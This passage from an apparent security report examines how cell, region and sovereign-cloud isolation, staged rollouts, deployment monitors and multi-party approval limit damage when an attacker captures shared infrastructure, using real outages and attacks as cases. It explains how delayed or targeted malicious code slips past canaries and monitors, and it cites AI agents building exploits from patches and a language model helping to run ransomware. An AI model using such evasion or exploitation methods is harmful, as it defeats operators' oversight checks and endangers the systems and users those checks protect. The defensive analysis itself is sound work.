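Engineers also have to keep the router's table correct as customers move between cells, because a wrong entry can send a company to a cell that has no record of it. A customer too large for any cell needs special treatment, such as its own cell or a finer partition key that splits its data. Cells may run different software versions for days during a release, so the router and the migration tool have to work with every version in use. Staff have to maintain alarms, backups and certificates for every cell, and most providers will have to automate this work. The automation becomes another shared component that a captor could use.

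Some tasks still need data from every cell. To count all the laptops that missed last week's security update, the provider has to query each cell and combine the answers. If each of 100 cells is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them are available at once only about 90% of the time. Providers often avoid this problem by copying data from every cell into one reporting database. This makes reports quick, but a captor can then read customers' data from the reporting database without entering any cell.

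## Regional and jurisdictional isolation

Cells divide a service by customer, and large cloud providers also divide it by place, at three levels. The smallest is the availability zone, which AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines as one or more data centres with redundant power and networking, in buildings separate from those of other zones. Several zones in one area make up a region, and a partition is a set of regions with its own identity system. According to AWS's *Partitions*, the company's commercial regions form one partition, its regions in China another, and GovCloud, which is for US government work, a third.

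| Neighbours | What they keep separate | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Zones in one region | Buildings, power and network connections | Regional services, such as the control plane that launches servers; the same local area |
| Regions in one partition | Also regional services, and stored data unless a customer copies it | The identity system, customer accounts and a few other global services |
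| Partitions of one provider | Also identity systems and credentials | The provider's owner and much of its software |

AWS credentials from one partition do not work in another, and AWS's tools for copying data between regions do not work across partitions. An attacker who steals one administrator account can therefore reach at most one partition. Similar separation probably protected Microsoft's national clouds from a serious flaw in Entra, the company's identity provider.

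### One identity system behind many regions

Amazon keeps its regions apart so that errors are less likely to spread between them, according to All Things Distributed. But customers want to use the same accounts everywhere, so some services are global. The most important is AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM), which decides who may do what. Its control plane for the commercial partition is in the Northern Virginia region. When an administrator changes a permission, AWS records the change there and sends it to every region, where IAM checks local requests against a read-only copy.

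If the IAM control plane in Virginia fails, the IAM data plane in Sydney can keep checking requests against the last permissions it received. This design, called static stability, works well for accidents. But a stolen account also keeps its permissions during the outage, because the company can't revoke them until the control plane returns. Someone who captured the control plane itself could make themselves an administrator, and the ordinary replication process would copy that permission to every region.

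### Three outages and the boundaries they crossed

The smallest of three recent failures began on 20 October 2026, when an underground cable fault cut the main supply to a Google data centre in London. Engineers had disconnected a second supply for repairs. Google Cloud (2026) found that the voltage sensors were on the live side of the open switch, so the controllers registered a healthy supply and didn't start the generators. The site had two controllers in case one failed, but both ran the same logic. One zone lost power when its batteries ran out.

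Google found no effects outside the London region, so the regional boundary held. The boundaries between zones were weaker. Services in the other two zones timed out waiting for components in the zone that lost power, and redirected work used up their spare capacity. Apigee X, which manages interfaces between programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to work. A scheduling mistake had put two copies in the failed zone, and affected customers saw errors for more than seven hours. The database service Bigtable worked as designed, switching customers who had paid for copies in other zones to those copies. Haranas reports that the main disruption lasted about six hours and affected Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds Bank, among others.

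The AWS failure of October 2025 began in a regional system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces it to the software that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. Three copies of a program, each in a different zone, apply plans that direct traffic to working servers. The failure took four steps:

1. One copy checked that its plan was current, then ran into long delays while applying it.
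2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which was now in use.

This left DynamoDB's regional address record empty, and none of the three copies could repair it. Running them in separate zones didn't help because they all wrote to that record. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble launching new servers in Virginia until the next afternoon.

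Servers that were already running kept working, even in Virginia. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use the copies, although these lagged behind the originals. But a few dependencies crossed the regional boundary. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS console in other regions. Redshift, a data-analysis service, rejected some users' queries worldwide because a defect made it call IAM in Virginia.

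AWS's Support Center moved to another region as planned and then locked customers out. AWS had designed it to ignore an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data instead. Someone who captures a component could exploit the same weakness by having it keep responding with whatever data they choose.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 reached every region within seconds. It started in Service Control, which checks requests against each customer's quotas and policies. According to Google's incident report, reposted by its customer Ventrata, each region has its own Service Control and database, but policy data spreads almost instantly to all of them. On 29 May, Google had begun installing new code region by region. The gradual rollout didn't reveal a flaw in the code because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.

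Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields was entered at Google. It reached every region, and each region's Service Control crashed repeatedly, according to passages quoted by Willison (2025). BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They had an off switch for the faulty check, and most regions recovered within two hours. One in the central United States took longer because its database became overloaded, according to TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates*.

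Regional separation worked for the code and partly for the recovery, since one region's overloaded database did not delay recovery in most other regions. It did not stop the policy record from spreading to every region. A captor who wanted to disrupt every region would look for a similar channel that sends data to all regions at once and whose contents they all accept.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

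Few attackers can send people to many data centres at once, but a state with drones can attack several without sending anyone. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

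By 2 March, drone strikes had badly impaired two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region, according to an AWS statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the damaged two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that this defeated the standard recovery plan, in which each zone backs up the others. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

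Even before the second zone failed, customers could not rely on moving to other zones in the Bahrain region. When the software company Kong tried to do so in early March, critical AWS services in the region were not responding, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). In May, customers of the database company MongoDB still could not move their Bahrain databases or restore them from backups, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

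In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved to other regions. AWS had been urging them to move since March (AWS notices on Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*), so customers probably saved a lot of data in the weeks between the two failures in Bahrain.

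The attackers destroyed infrastructure rather than capturing it, and they gained no power over AWS's other regions. The distance between regions contained the damage, which the shorter distance between zones within a region failed to do. The attack also showed that moving to another region can conflict with laws that keep data inside a country. AWS suggested moving to the United States, Europe or Asia, but a company that had to keep its data in Bahrain had no second AWS region there.

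### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud extends this separation to staff, companies and law, so that a country or bloc can use a large provider's technology without giving foreigners control of it. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany on 15 January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes a system that only EU residents operate, with its own identity service and billing. According to Patience's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* (2026), Amazon plans to eventually employ only EU citizens there.

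A German company holds the certificates that prove the service's identity to other computers. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that company's parent is also German. As for updates, Amazon promises that authorized EU staff will have access to a copy of the source code in exceptional cases, and that the service can run indefinitely without contact with the rest of the world.

Amazon still owns all of this, and an American court or government can still give Amazon orders. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. It is uncertain whether owning a subsidiary amounts to control when only the subsidiary's staff can operate the machines. The practical effect would depend on what the order demanded:

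- **Customers' data:** Amazon's American staff should be unable to fetch it themselves, so Amazon would have to instruct the German company, whose managers might refuse because European law forbids it. An owner can usually replace managers. Customers are safer if they encrypt data with keys that Amazon never holds, but then Amazon's servers can store the data without being able to process it.
- **Shutting the service down:** The separate systems and the copy of the code are meant for this case. The European staff would then have to maintain more than 90 services without the engineers who wrote most of them.
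- **A hidden change in an update:** If most new code still comes from Amazon's engineers elsewhere, as seems likely, the European staff would have to spot the change themselves.

In *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, Mogull (2026) calls the service a tremendous advance but warns businesses that it has limits. According to CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch*, many buyers doubt that any provider headquartered outside Europe can offer credible sovereignty.

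### The case for control-plane sovereignty

Stark and Wilkie (2026) argue in *Sovereign 2.0* that governments have paid too much attention to where data is stored and too little to who can run the service. A system can keep every file inside a country and still depend on foreign support staff, identity providers or monitoring services. They propose keeping six things under local authority: policy decisions, administrators' access, cryptographic keys, the movement of data, logs, and command during emergencies. Other layers can remain foreign as long as no single provider or government can dictate what happens in a crisis.

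The design gives administrators authority in only one jurisdiction, for a limited time, and after several people approve. Keys stay in local hardware. Officials decide before an emergency who may move a service abroad or relax a rule during one. The Gulf strikes support deciding this in advance, since customers who delayed moving out of Bahrain lost the chance.

Some governments have begun to adopt parts of this approach. France's SecNumCloud certification aims to protect sensitive data from foreign laws as well as from criminals. The European Commission scores bids for a €180 million cloud contract against eight sovereignty objectives.

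The proposal is untested. Stark and Wilkie, who work for the consultancy Accenture as well as a university, describe it as a design analysis and call for trials on real systems. They also concede that it would make systems more complex and that requiring local approval for outside support could slow incident response.

Local control protects people only from captors outside the boundary. If the staff, keys and emergency powers are all in one country, that country's government can compel everyone it needs. A journalist investigating that government might be safer with a foreign provider, or with data split between two jurisdictions. Local control also doesn't make software independent. A flaw in code that Amazon runs in every partition could let an attacker into all of them, even though no password works in more than one.

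### What isolation costs

Spare capacity is the most direct cost. Suppose a service needs 300 servers, spread across three zones. To survive the loss of one zone, it needs 150 in each, or 450 in total. To survive the loss of two at once, as in the UAE, it needs 300 in each, or 900 in total. Adding 300 servers in a distant region to the 450 brings the total to only 750, and also covers the loss of the entire first region. For static stability, the spare servers must already be running, as AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1* advises.

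Distance slows a service down. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip takes at least half a millisecond between data centres 50 kilometres apart and at least 50 milliseconds between those 5,000 kilometres apart. Waiting for a distant copy to confirm every change will make a database feel slow to its users, but not waiting risks losing the latest changes when a region fails.

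A sovereign cloud duplicates nearly everything, including staff. Amazon plans to spend more than €7.8 billion on its German site by 2040, which it expects to support an average of 2,800 full-time jobs a year, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. A provider can normally hand night-time problems to staff on another continent, but a cloud that only EU residents may operate needs its own night shift. Customers may also have to wait for features, and AWS warns that services and capabilities in the European cloud may differ from those in its documentation.

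Separation also makes it harder to recognize an attack that spans several partitions. If an intruder tries the same technique in five partitions, five security teams may each see only a minor incident. A company can collect all its logs in one place to spot the pattern, but those logs contain information about systems and users that the partitions were supposed to keep apart. If the central monitoring system can also issue commands, such as disabling accounts, anyone who captures it can reach every partition.

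## Staged and canary rollouts

Cells and regions can stop a failure from spreading, but they help much less if engineers install the same bad change everywhere at once. A staged rollout releases a change to a small group of systems first and then to more of them, with checks between stages. Engineers call the first group the canary and often call the later groups rings.

### From canary to full release

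Suppose a company wants to install a new version of its security software on 10,000 laptops. The rollout might go like this:

1. The rollout system installs the new version on a canary of 100 laptops that includes every common model.
2. It collects health signals, such as crashes, error rates and processor load, from the canary and from laptops that still have the old version.
3. It waits a day, because some faults take hours to appear.
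4. If the canary looks no worse than the other laptops, the system updates 1,000 laptops and waits two days, then 5,000 and waits two more, and then the rest.
5. If a signal crosses its limit at any stage, the system stops the rollout automatically.
6. It then rolls back, which means putting the previous version back on the laptops that received the new one.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is important to compare the canary with unchanged machines. Traffic varies with the time of day and the day of the week, so a fixed limit on errors may raise a false alarm on a busy afternoon. A control group of unchanged machines is exposed to the same changes in traffic as the canary.

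Rollback works best when engineers have kept the exact copy of the software that ran before, though even then it doesn't bring back deleted files. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (Gavrilov and Ylli, 2026) advises against rebuilding an older version from its source code, because the result may differ. It cites a study in which only four of 1,096 packaged programs came out identical when rebuilt.

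Feature flags and A/B tests resemble staged rollouts but have other purposes. A feature flag is a switch in installed software that lets engineers turn a function on or off without a new release. An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions to find out which one they prefer or use more, and both versions may run for weeks. Flags can undermine a staged rollout if engineers release new code in stages with its flag off and then turn the flag on for everyone at once, because the new code didn't run during the stages.

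### The chance of seeing a fault

Let *q* be the chance that one system shows a fault during the waiting time, and *n* the number of systems that engineers observe. If the systems behave independently, the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For a fault that appears on one laptop in a thousand (*q* = 0.1%), the example rollout gives these chances:

| Stage | Laptops updated so far | Wait | Chance that at least one shows the fault |
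|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100 | 1 day | 9.5% |
| First ring | 1,000 | 2 days | 63% |
| Second ring | 5,000 | 2 days | 99.3% |

The canary will probably miss a fault this rare, though it would almost certainly reveal one that affects a tenth of laptops.

Somebody also has to recognise the fault. If 1% of laptops crash during any waiting period anyway, the second ring will typically have 50 ordinary crashes, give or take about seven. Five extra crashes won't stand out unless they leave a distinctive error message. Meta's engineers can therefore skip some checks on the smallest canaries, where the results would mostly be noise.

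The formula also assumes that the canary resembles the other systems. A fault that affects only one laptop model has a *q* of zero in a canary without that model. A fault that needs unusual conditions, like the heavy traffic that triggered the dormant Microsoft 365 defect, also has a *q* of zero if those conditions don't occur in the canary.

### Changes written to pass the test

A captor can make *q* zero by delaying the attack. The example rollout takes five days, so malicious code that does nothing until day six will pass every stage. With *q* = 0, the formula gives zero for any *n*, so adding canaries makes no difference. A longer wait helps only if the captor isn't willing to delay the attack that long. The code can also be triggered by a signal over the internet instead of a set date.

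A captor can also write malicious code that acts only on chosen machines. If the captor wants to spy on 50 machines out of a million, a random canary group of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them, and a captor who can read the list of canaries can keep the code inactive on them. Health signals probably wouldn't reveal the spying anyway, because they measure crashes and delays, and a program that copies documents may cause neither.

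Engineers can make this harder by choosing a new canary at random for each release and keeping the choice secret. They can also set the clocks on some test machines forward, which may set off a date trigger but not one that waits for a signal. The waiting time also gives people several days to inspect the code itself before most machines run it.

Staging limits the damage much more when the captor acts quickly. If an update wiped laptops as soon as it was installed, the system would stop it after it had wiped 100 of the 10,000. But this assumes that the captor can't shorten the waits, mark a failed check as passed or move every laptop into the canary group. Someone who captures the rollout system can often do all three, so the stages are a much stronger limit if a separate system with different administrators enforces them.

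### When configuration skips the stages

Many companies release new software in stages but send new settings and data to every machine at once. The security company CrowdStrike did this on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack and receives frequent files describing new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version of Falcon released in February introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the early files accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing 21st value. The 19 July file required a check of that field, so Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because Falcon ran in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

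In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Staging the February version more slowly would hardly have helped, because *q* was zero until a file used the last field. For the July file *q* was close to one, so a canary of ten machines would almost certainly have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike now sends these files to a canary group first and then to successive rings, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

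Cloudflare had two similar outages in late 2025. One, on 18 November, began while engineers were gradually changing permissions in a database. Every five minutes, the database produced a file that helps Cloudflare's servers distinguish bots from people, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network because bot operators change tactics quickly. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, the updated parts of the database listed many entries twice, which pushed the file over a size limit and made traffic-handling software fail. Cloudflare had staged the database change but not the release of the resulting file. The staging also made the fault harder to diagnose, because each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic recovered after about three hours.

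The second outage began on 5 December, while Cloudflare was gradually rolling out an urgent change to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change didn't work with an internal testing tool, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the engineers followed a standard procedure but had never used this off switch on the type of rule that ran the tool. Using it exposed a bug that had existed for years, and sites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. Automated alerts came three minutes after the tool was turned off, so even a ten-minute canary would probably have caught the bug.

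Two weeks later, in *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare announced a plan to roll out configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. Changes would go first to its own employees, then to free customers, then to a growing share of everyone else. Cloudflare said instant global changes were often useful but rarely necessary.

The cleanup job that withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses in February 2026 was part of this work. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that the job was meant to improve reliability. According to Tuber and Trumic's *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (2026), the release finished at 17:46 and the job first ran at 17:56. The faulty code did nothing until its release was complete, which made it an accidental delayed trigger. Any change the job made to the address database took effect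 across the network immediately.

The job withdrew the blocks slowly, which limited the damage. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, and withdrawing all 4,306 at that rate would have taken more than three hours. Stopping the job did not restore the addresses, and the last 300 or so took another four hours to come back because a bug had also deleted their settings. Some customers could restore their own addresses, but Laravel's were locked until Cloudflare released them, and its hosting service was down for over three hours (Laravel, 2026).

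By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the plan. A system called Snapstone now packages most internal configuration changes, releases them gradually and rolls them back automatically if health signals worsen. Changes to the service that runs customers' code reach free customers first and the most critical customers more slowly. Free customers therefore bear more of the risk from bad changes, though they also get security fixes sooner.

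### Automatic monitors

Large providers make so many changes that people can't check each one. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had more than 300 deployments a day when its engineers studied it, and nearly half of its clusters of machines received several on the same day. If a machine crashed, any of those deployments might have caused it. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the monitor that Microsoft built to find the deployment responsible and stop it.

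Gandalf first looks for faults that occur far more often than expected from the past month's records. To find which update is to blame, it counts each fault on a machine against every component updated there beforehand and in favour of every component updated there afterwards, giving the most weight to faults in the first hour after an update. It also checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that received the update. A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each installation and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days, and in one case it traced crashes to an update that machines had received one to three days earlier.

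Li and colleagues measured Gandalf's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, and its recall, the share of bad rollouts it caught. For data plane updates in 2018, they report 92.4% precision and 100% recall, by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, though smaller problems could have got through. For the control plane, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall across more than 1,200 deployments. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. By the usual definition, catching 37 of 39 problems is a recall of about 95%, so the 99.8% seems to be the share of approved deployments that were safe.

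Gandalf missed one of those two problems because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. A captor could arrange either condition. In another case, a faulty update deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble, and Gandalf later attributed the failure to a different update that tried to use the folder. Staff can also ignore the monitor. One team dismissed a warning as irrelevant and had its release manager ask to bypass it, but Gandalf flagged the problem again at the next stage, and the warning proved correct.

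The newer study, from Meta, describes a monitor that every code and configuration change has to pass. KL and colleagues found that false alarms were the main burden of running it, because engineers stop investigating checks that often fail for no reason. Over a year, better default checks and tools for testing them against old data cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. They don't report how many bad changes the monitor missed. Neither study tested deliberate sabotage. A patient captor could set off false alarms until engineers loosened the check.

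### Patching quickly against patching carefully

Each day of waiting also leaves known security flaws open on machines that haven't received the fix. In the example rollout, the average laptop waits 3.8 days for its update. Attackers can use that time, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal what the patch fixed. They may get the new version from a laptop in the canary group, while 99% of laptops are still vulnerable.

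AI makes this comparison much easier. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the old and patched versions of programs with 100 real flaws, but no source code or description of the flaws. With its safeguards off, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88 cases and built a working attack in 20. On a subset of 20 programs, it succeeded with five when it had the patched version and with two when it didn't. The difference is only three programs, but it supports the idea that a patch helps attackers. With standard protections turned on, the agent could attack only two of the 20 cases where it had previously built a working attack.

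Defenders also have many more patches to install. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) counts about 1,093 flaws in Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026, the second month in a row above 1,000. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon figures in which the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. It also cites an estimate that attackers now typically exploit a flaw within two days of its disclosure.

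These figures suggest that staging is a small part of the delay. Cutting 3.8 days from 43 would still leave more than five weeks, which probably go on approvals, testing, scheduling and machines that nobody gets around to patching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations set a target for how quickly critical patches reach every affected machine, then work out which of their safeguards are vital and which are bureaucratic inertia. Staging can also be expensive to build. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* argues that staging configuration changes makes little sense at smaller companies, because it slows down product development and every deployment.

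### The emergency channel

A fast channel for urgent patches is a natural solution, but it helps a captor if it reaches every machine at once and skips the checks. The captor could label a malicious update urgent, or wait for a real emergency, when staff are less likely to ask questions. If hundreds of patches a month qualify as urgent, one more will attract little attention.

Companies can reserve the channel for the few flaws that need it. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to rank patches by real-world risk instead of severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). For the most serious flaws, it gave them three days to fix the vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The last two options protect a system without rushing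 out new code. In October, CISA gave agencies only two days to deal with flaws in the programming language PHP (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

Network filters that block attacks on a flaw can also protect systems until they are patched. *REFN* (2025) proposes using machine learning to produce such filters within a day, compared with an average of almost five days or more for ordinary patching. However, a bad filter can block legitimate traffic everywhere, so filters need canary rollouts too. Cloudflare's December outage began with an attempt to improve this kind of protection.

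For patches that can't wait, a company can shorten the stages instead of skipping them. With an hour at each stage, the average laptop in the example would wait 2.4 hours instead of 3.8 days. Hour-long stages would catch a crash like CrowdStrike's but miss faults that take a day to appear. Having more staff watch the rollout can make up for some of the lost time. When Microsoft had to patch millions of machines against two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, it tuned Gandalf to catch as many problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate them.

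A company can also limit the fast channel to certain actions, such as blocking a network address or restoring an earlier version that it has already tested. New code would still have to go through the stages or need approval from several people. Even an off switch can do harm. Cloudflare's caused an outage, and a captor could use one to disable the security software on every laptop.

A separate system can cap the speed of any change. Tuber and Trumic describe a planned circuit breaker that would halt changes spreading too quickly or too widely. With a cap of 500 laptops an hour, an emergency patch could reach all 10,000 in 20 hours, well within CISA's three days. A captor who started wiping laptops and lost access after an hour would have reached 500 of them, but one who planted code with a delayed trigger could reach them all by waiting 20 hours.

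## Multi-party authorization for updates and destructive commands

Rate limits restrict how much an attacker can do in an hour, but one stolen account is still enough to start an attack. Multi-party authorization requires at least *k* of *n* separate parties to approve an action before it runs. If wiping a laptop needs approval from two of three named administrators, a thief with one administrator's password can request a wipe but can't carry it out alone.

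Companies use three forms of this rule:

- **Code review:** a colleague reads new code before it is merged, which means added to the shared copy that the company builds its software from.
- **Console approval:** an administrator requests an action in a management console, and the console waits for another administrator to agree.
- **Signatures checked by the device:** approvers sign an update or command with their own secret keys, and the receiving device counts the signatures before it obeys.

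| Form | What enforces the rule | Captor with one approver's account or key | Captor of the console or release system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Code repository | Needs a colleague's approval | Can send out code that nobody reviewed |
| Console approval | Console | Needs another administrator's approval | Can mark any request as approved |
| Signatures checked by the device | Each device | Needs *k* − 1 more signatures | Can delay or withhold commands, but not forge them |

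Only the last form still works if the console is captured, because the console can then deliver commands but not approve them. Even this fails if the console can change the device's list of trusted keys, or if the device accepts unsigned scripts that can erase a disk. Laptops managed through Intune carry out a wipe order from the service without checking for approvers' signatures.

### How many approvers

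If each signer is compromised with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a captor controls at least two of three is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 5%, this is about 0.73%. The same method gives the chance that too few signers are available to approve anything. The table assumes each signer is unavailable 10% of the time.

| Rule | Captor controls enough signers | Too few signers available |
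|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring everyone's approval is safest against capture, but one absent person can then block every update and destructive command. Compared with a 2-of-3 rule, a 3-of-5 rule forces an attacker to capture more approvers and still works when more of them are absent, but it requires finding two more trustworthy people.

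These figures assume that signers are compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in their shared identity provider, compromises all of them, the risk rises to 1.7% for 2-of-3 and 1.1% for 3-of-5. The two extra signers then reduce the risk by a much smaller proportion.

An administrator who can create approvers is a bigger problem. If that administrator has a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk under a 3-of-5 rule is about 5.1%, and adding signers cannot bring it below 5%. With four such administrators, the chance that at least one is compromised is 18.5%.

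Large groups weaken the rule too. Many consoles let any administrator make a request and any member of a group approve it. With ten administrators and three separate approvers, each with a 5% chance of compromise, a captor has a 5.7% chance of controlling at least one of each, nearly eight times the risk under 2-of-3.

### Reviewed code at Google

Code review achieves little if an engineer can skip it by running a private build. Google closes this gap with Binary Authorization for Borg, a check built into Borg, the system that assigns programs to Google's servers. It works roughly as follows:

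1. An engineer proposes a change, and a second engineer approves it before it is merged.
2. A central build system compiles the merged code and signs a record of where the program came from.
3. The team responsible for each service sets a policy, for example that its programs must come from reviewed code.
4. When someone asks Borg to run a program, the check compares the signed record with the policy and can refuse the request.
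5. Google keeps checking programs after they start, in case one no longer complies.

With multi-party authorization, an engineer with valid credentials can't simply run unreviewed code on a service that handles users' data. But the servers never receive the reviewers' own signatures. They rely on the build system's record and the authorization service's decision, so someone who captures either system can pass off unreviewed code as reviewed.

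### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped devices across Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment and orthopaedic implants. They reportedly took over an administrator account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant. They then ordered the wipes through Intune. The threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, citing BleepingComputer, says they wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. A bulk order in Intune can cover up to 100 devices, so wiping that many would take about 800 orders, or one every 13.5 seconds for three hours.

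Handala, an Iran-linked group, claimed that its attack on Stryker affected more than 200,000 devices. According to Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack*, the group said the attack was partly retaliation for the American bombing of a girls' school in Iran. SecurityWeek reports some indication that the attackers used credentials stolen by malware. Stryker has not publicly confirmed the full sequence of events.

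Stryker at first found no malware. It later disclosed in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. The attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping, and the shipping delays forced some patients' procedures to be rescheduled. Twelve days after the attack, Stryker was still bringing critical plants back online. Its medical products remained safe to use because they ran separately from its internal Microsoft systems.

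A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to give each administrator only the permissions they need and to use login methods that resist phishing. It also told them to require a second administrator's approval for wipes, scripts, role changes and other sensitive actions.

### Whether a second approver would have stopped it

Intune already had a multi-party authorization feature. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains that the requester writes a justification, a member of an approver group approves the request, and the requester then returns to complete the action. Not even a Global Administrator can approve their own request.

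Reinhard (2026) writes in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* that the feature would have stopped the Stryker attack, but also warns that it gives no protection once a Global Administrator is compromised, because the attacker can then create a second account, add it to the approver group and approve their own requests. Both claims can be true only if the Stryker attackers had no Global Administrator account, but they reportedly created one. They also defaced the company's login page, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya takes as a sign of a high level of access.

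A second approver would therefore have stopped someone who could only manage devices, but probably not these attackers. Intune's approval rule can cover changes to which groups hold a role, but administrators choose the members of those groups in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Adding an approver there would have taken the attackers a few more steps, and staff might have noticed the new approver, though not necessarily within three hours.

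The remedy is to require approval to become a Global Administrator as well. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) recommends that nobody hold the role permanently for managing devices. Administrators would activate it for at most an hour, with approval from a small group of senior staff. An intruder could still hijack an account during that hour, or find someone who can change the activation rules.

### Storm-3168 and deletion locks

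Intune's approval rule also applies only to people. Reinhard points out that a program with its own login and the right permissions can wipe devices without anyone's approval. Such machine identities, which Microsoft calls service principals, can be as powerful as administrators.

*Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes an attack that used two of them to destroy resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Storm-3168 is Microsoft's name for a group also known as JADEPUFFER. The security company Sysdig had described an earlier attack by the group as the first ransomware operation that a language model helped run from start to finish.

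The Azure attack took about 18 hours in early June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). The attackers explored for nearly 16 hours with the first service principal, performing more than 300 read operations. With the second, they made more than 150 attempts to destroy resources or collect credentials in 35 minutes. More than 100 of these were attempts to delete storage accounts within about seven minutes, so a person approving each one would have had about four seconds to decide.

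Most of the targeted storage accounts were lost. All the attempts to delete databases failed, but only because the attackers used an unsupported version of Azure's interface. They also targeted the locks that protect recovery resources.

A deletion lock on an Azure resource prevents even users with permission to delete the resource from doing so (Microsoft, *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*). An attacker has to remove the lock first. An identity with Azure's Contributor role can't do this, although it can delete storage accounts. An Owner can do both, so the lock only adds a step.

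Microsoft recommends locks for every storage account but warns that someone can still delete or overwrite the data inside a locked account. A lock counts as multi-party authorization only if different people control the lock and the resource. LaPorte (2026), in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem*, draws a similar lesson from Storm-3168, that narrower permissions leave a hijacked identity with fewer resources to attack, but the remaining resources still need independent safeguards.

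### Signatures that the device checks

The strongest independent safeguard is for the device to check the approvals itself. It can count several ordinary signatures or verify a single threshold signature that the signers produce jointly.

In a simple 2-of-3 scheme, a program draws a line whose height at zero is the secret key and gives each signer a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key. To sign, two signers each use their own point to make a partial signature, without having to put their points together. The partial signatures combine into one that looks ordinary, so existing devices can check it without new software.

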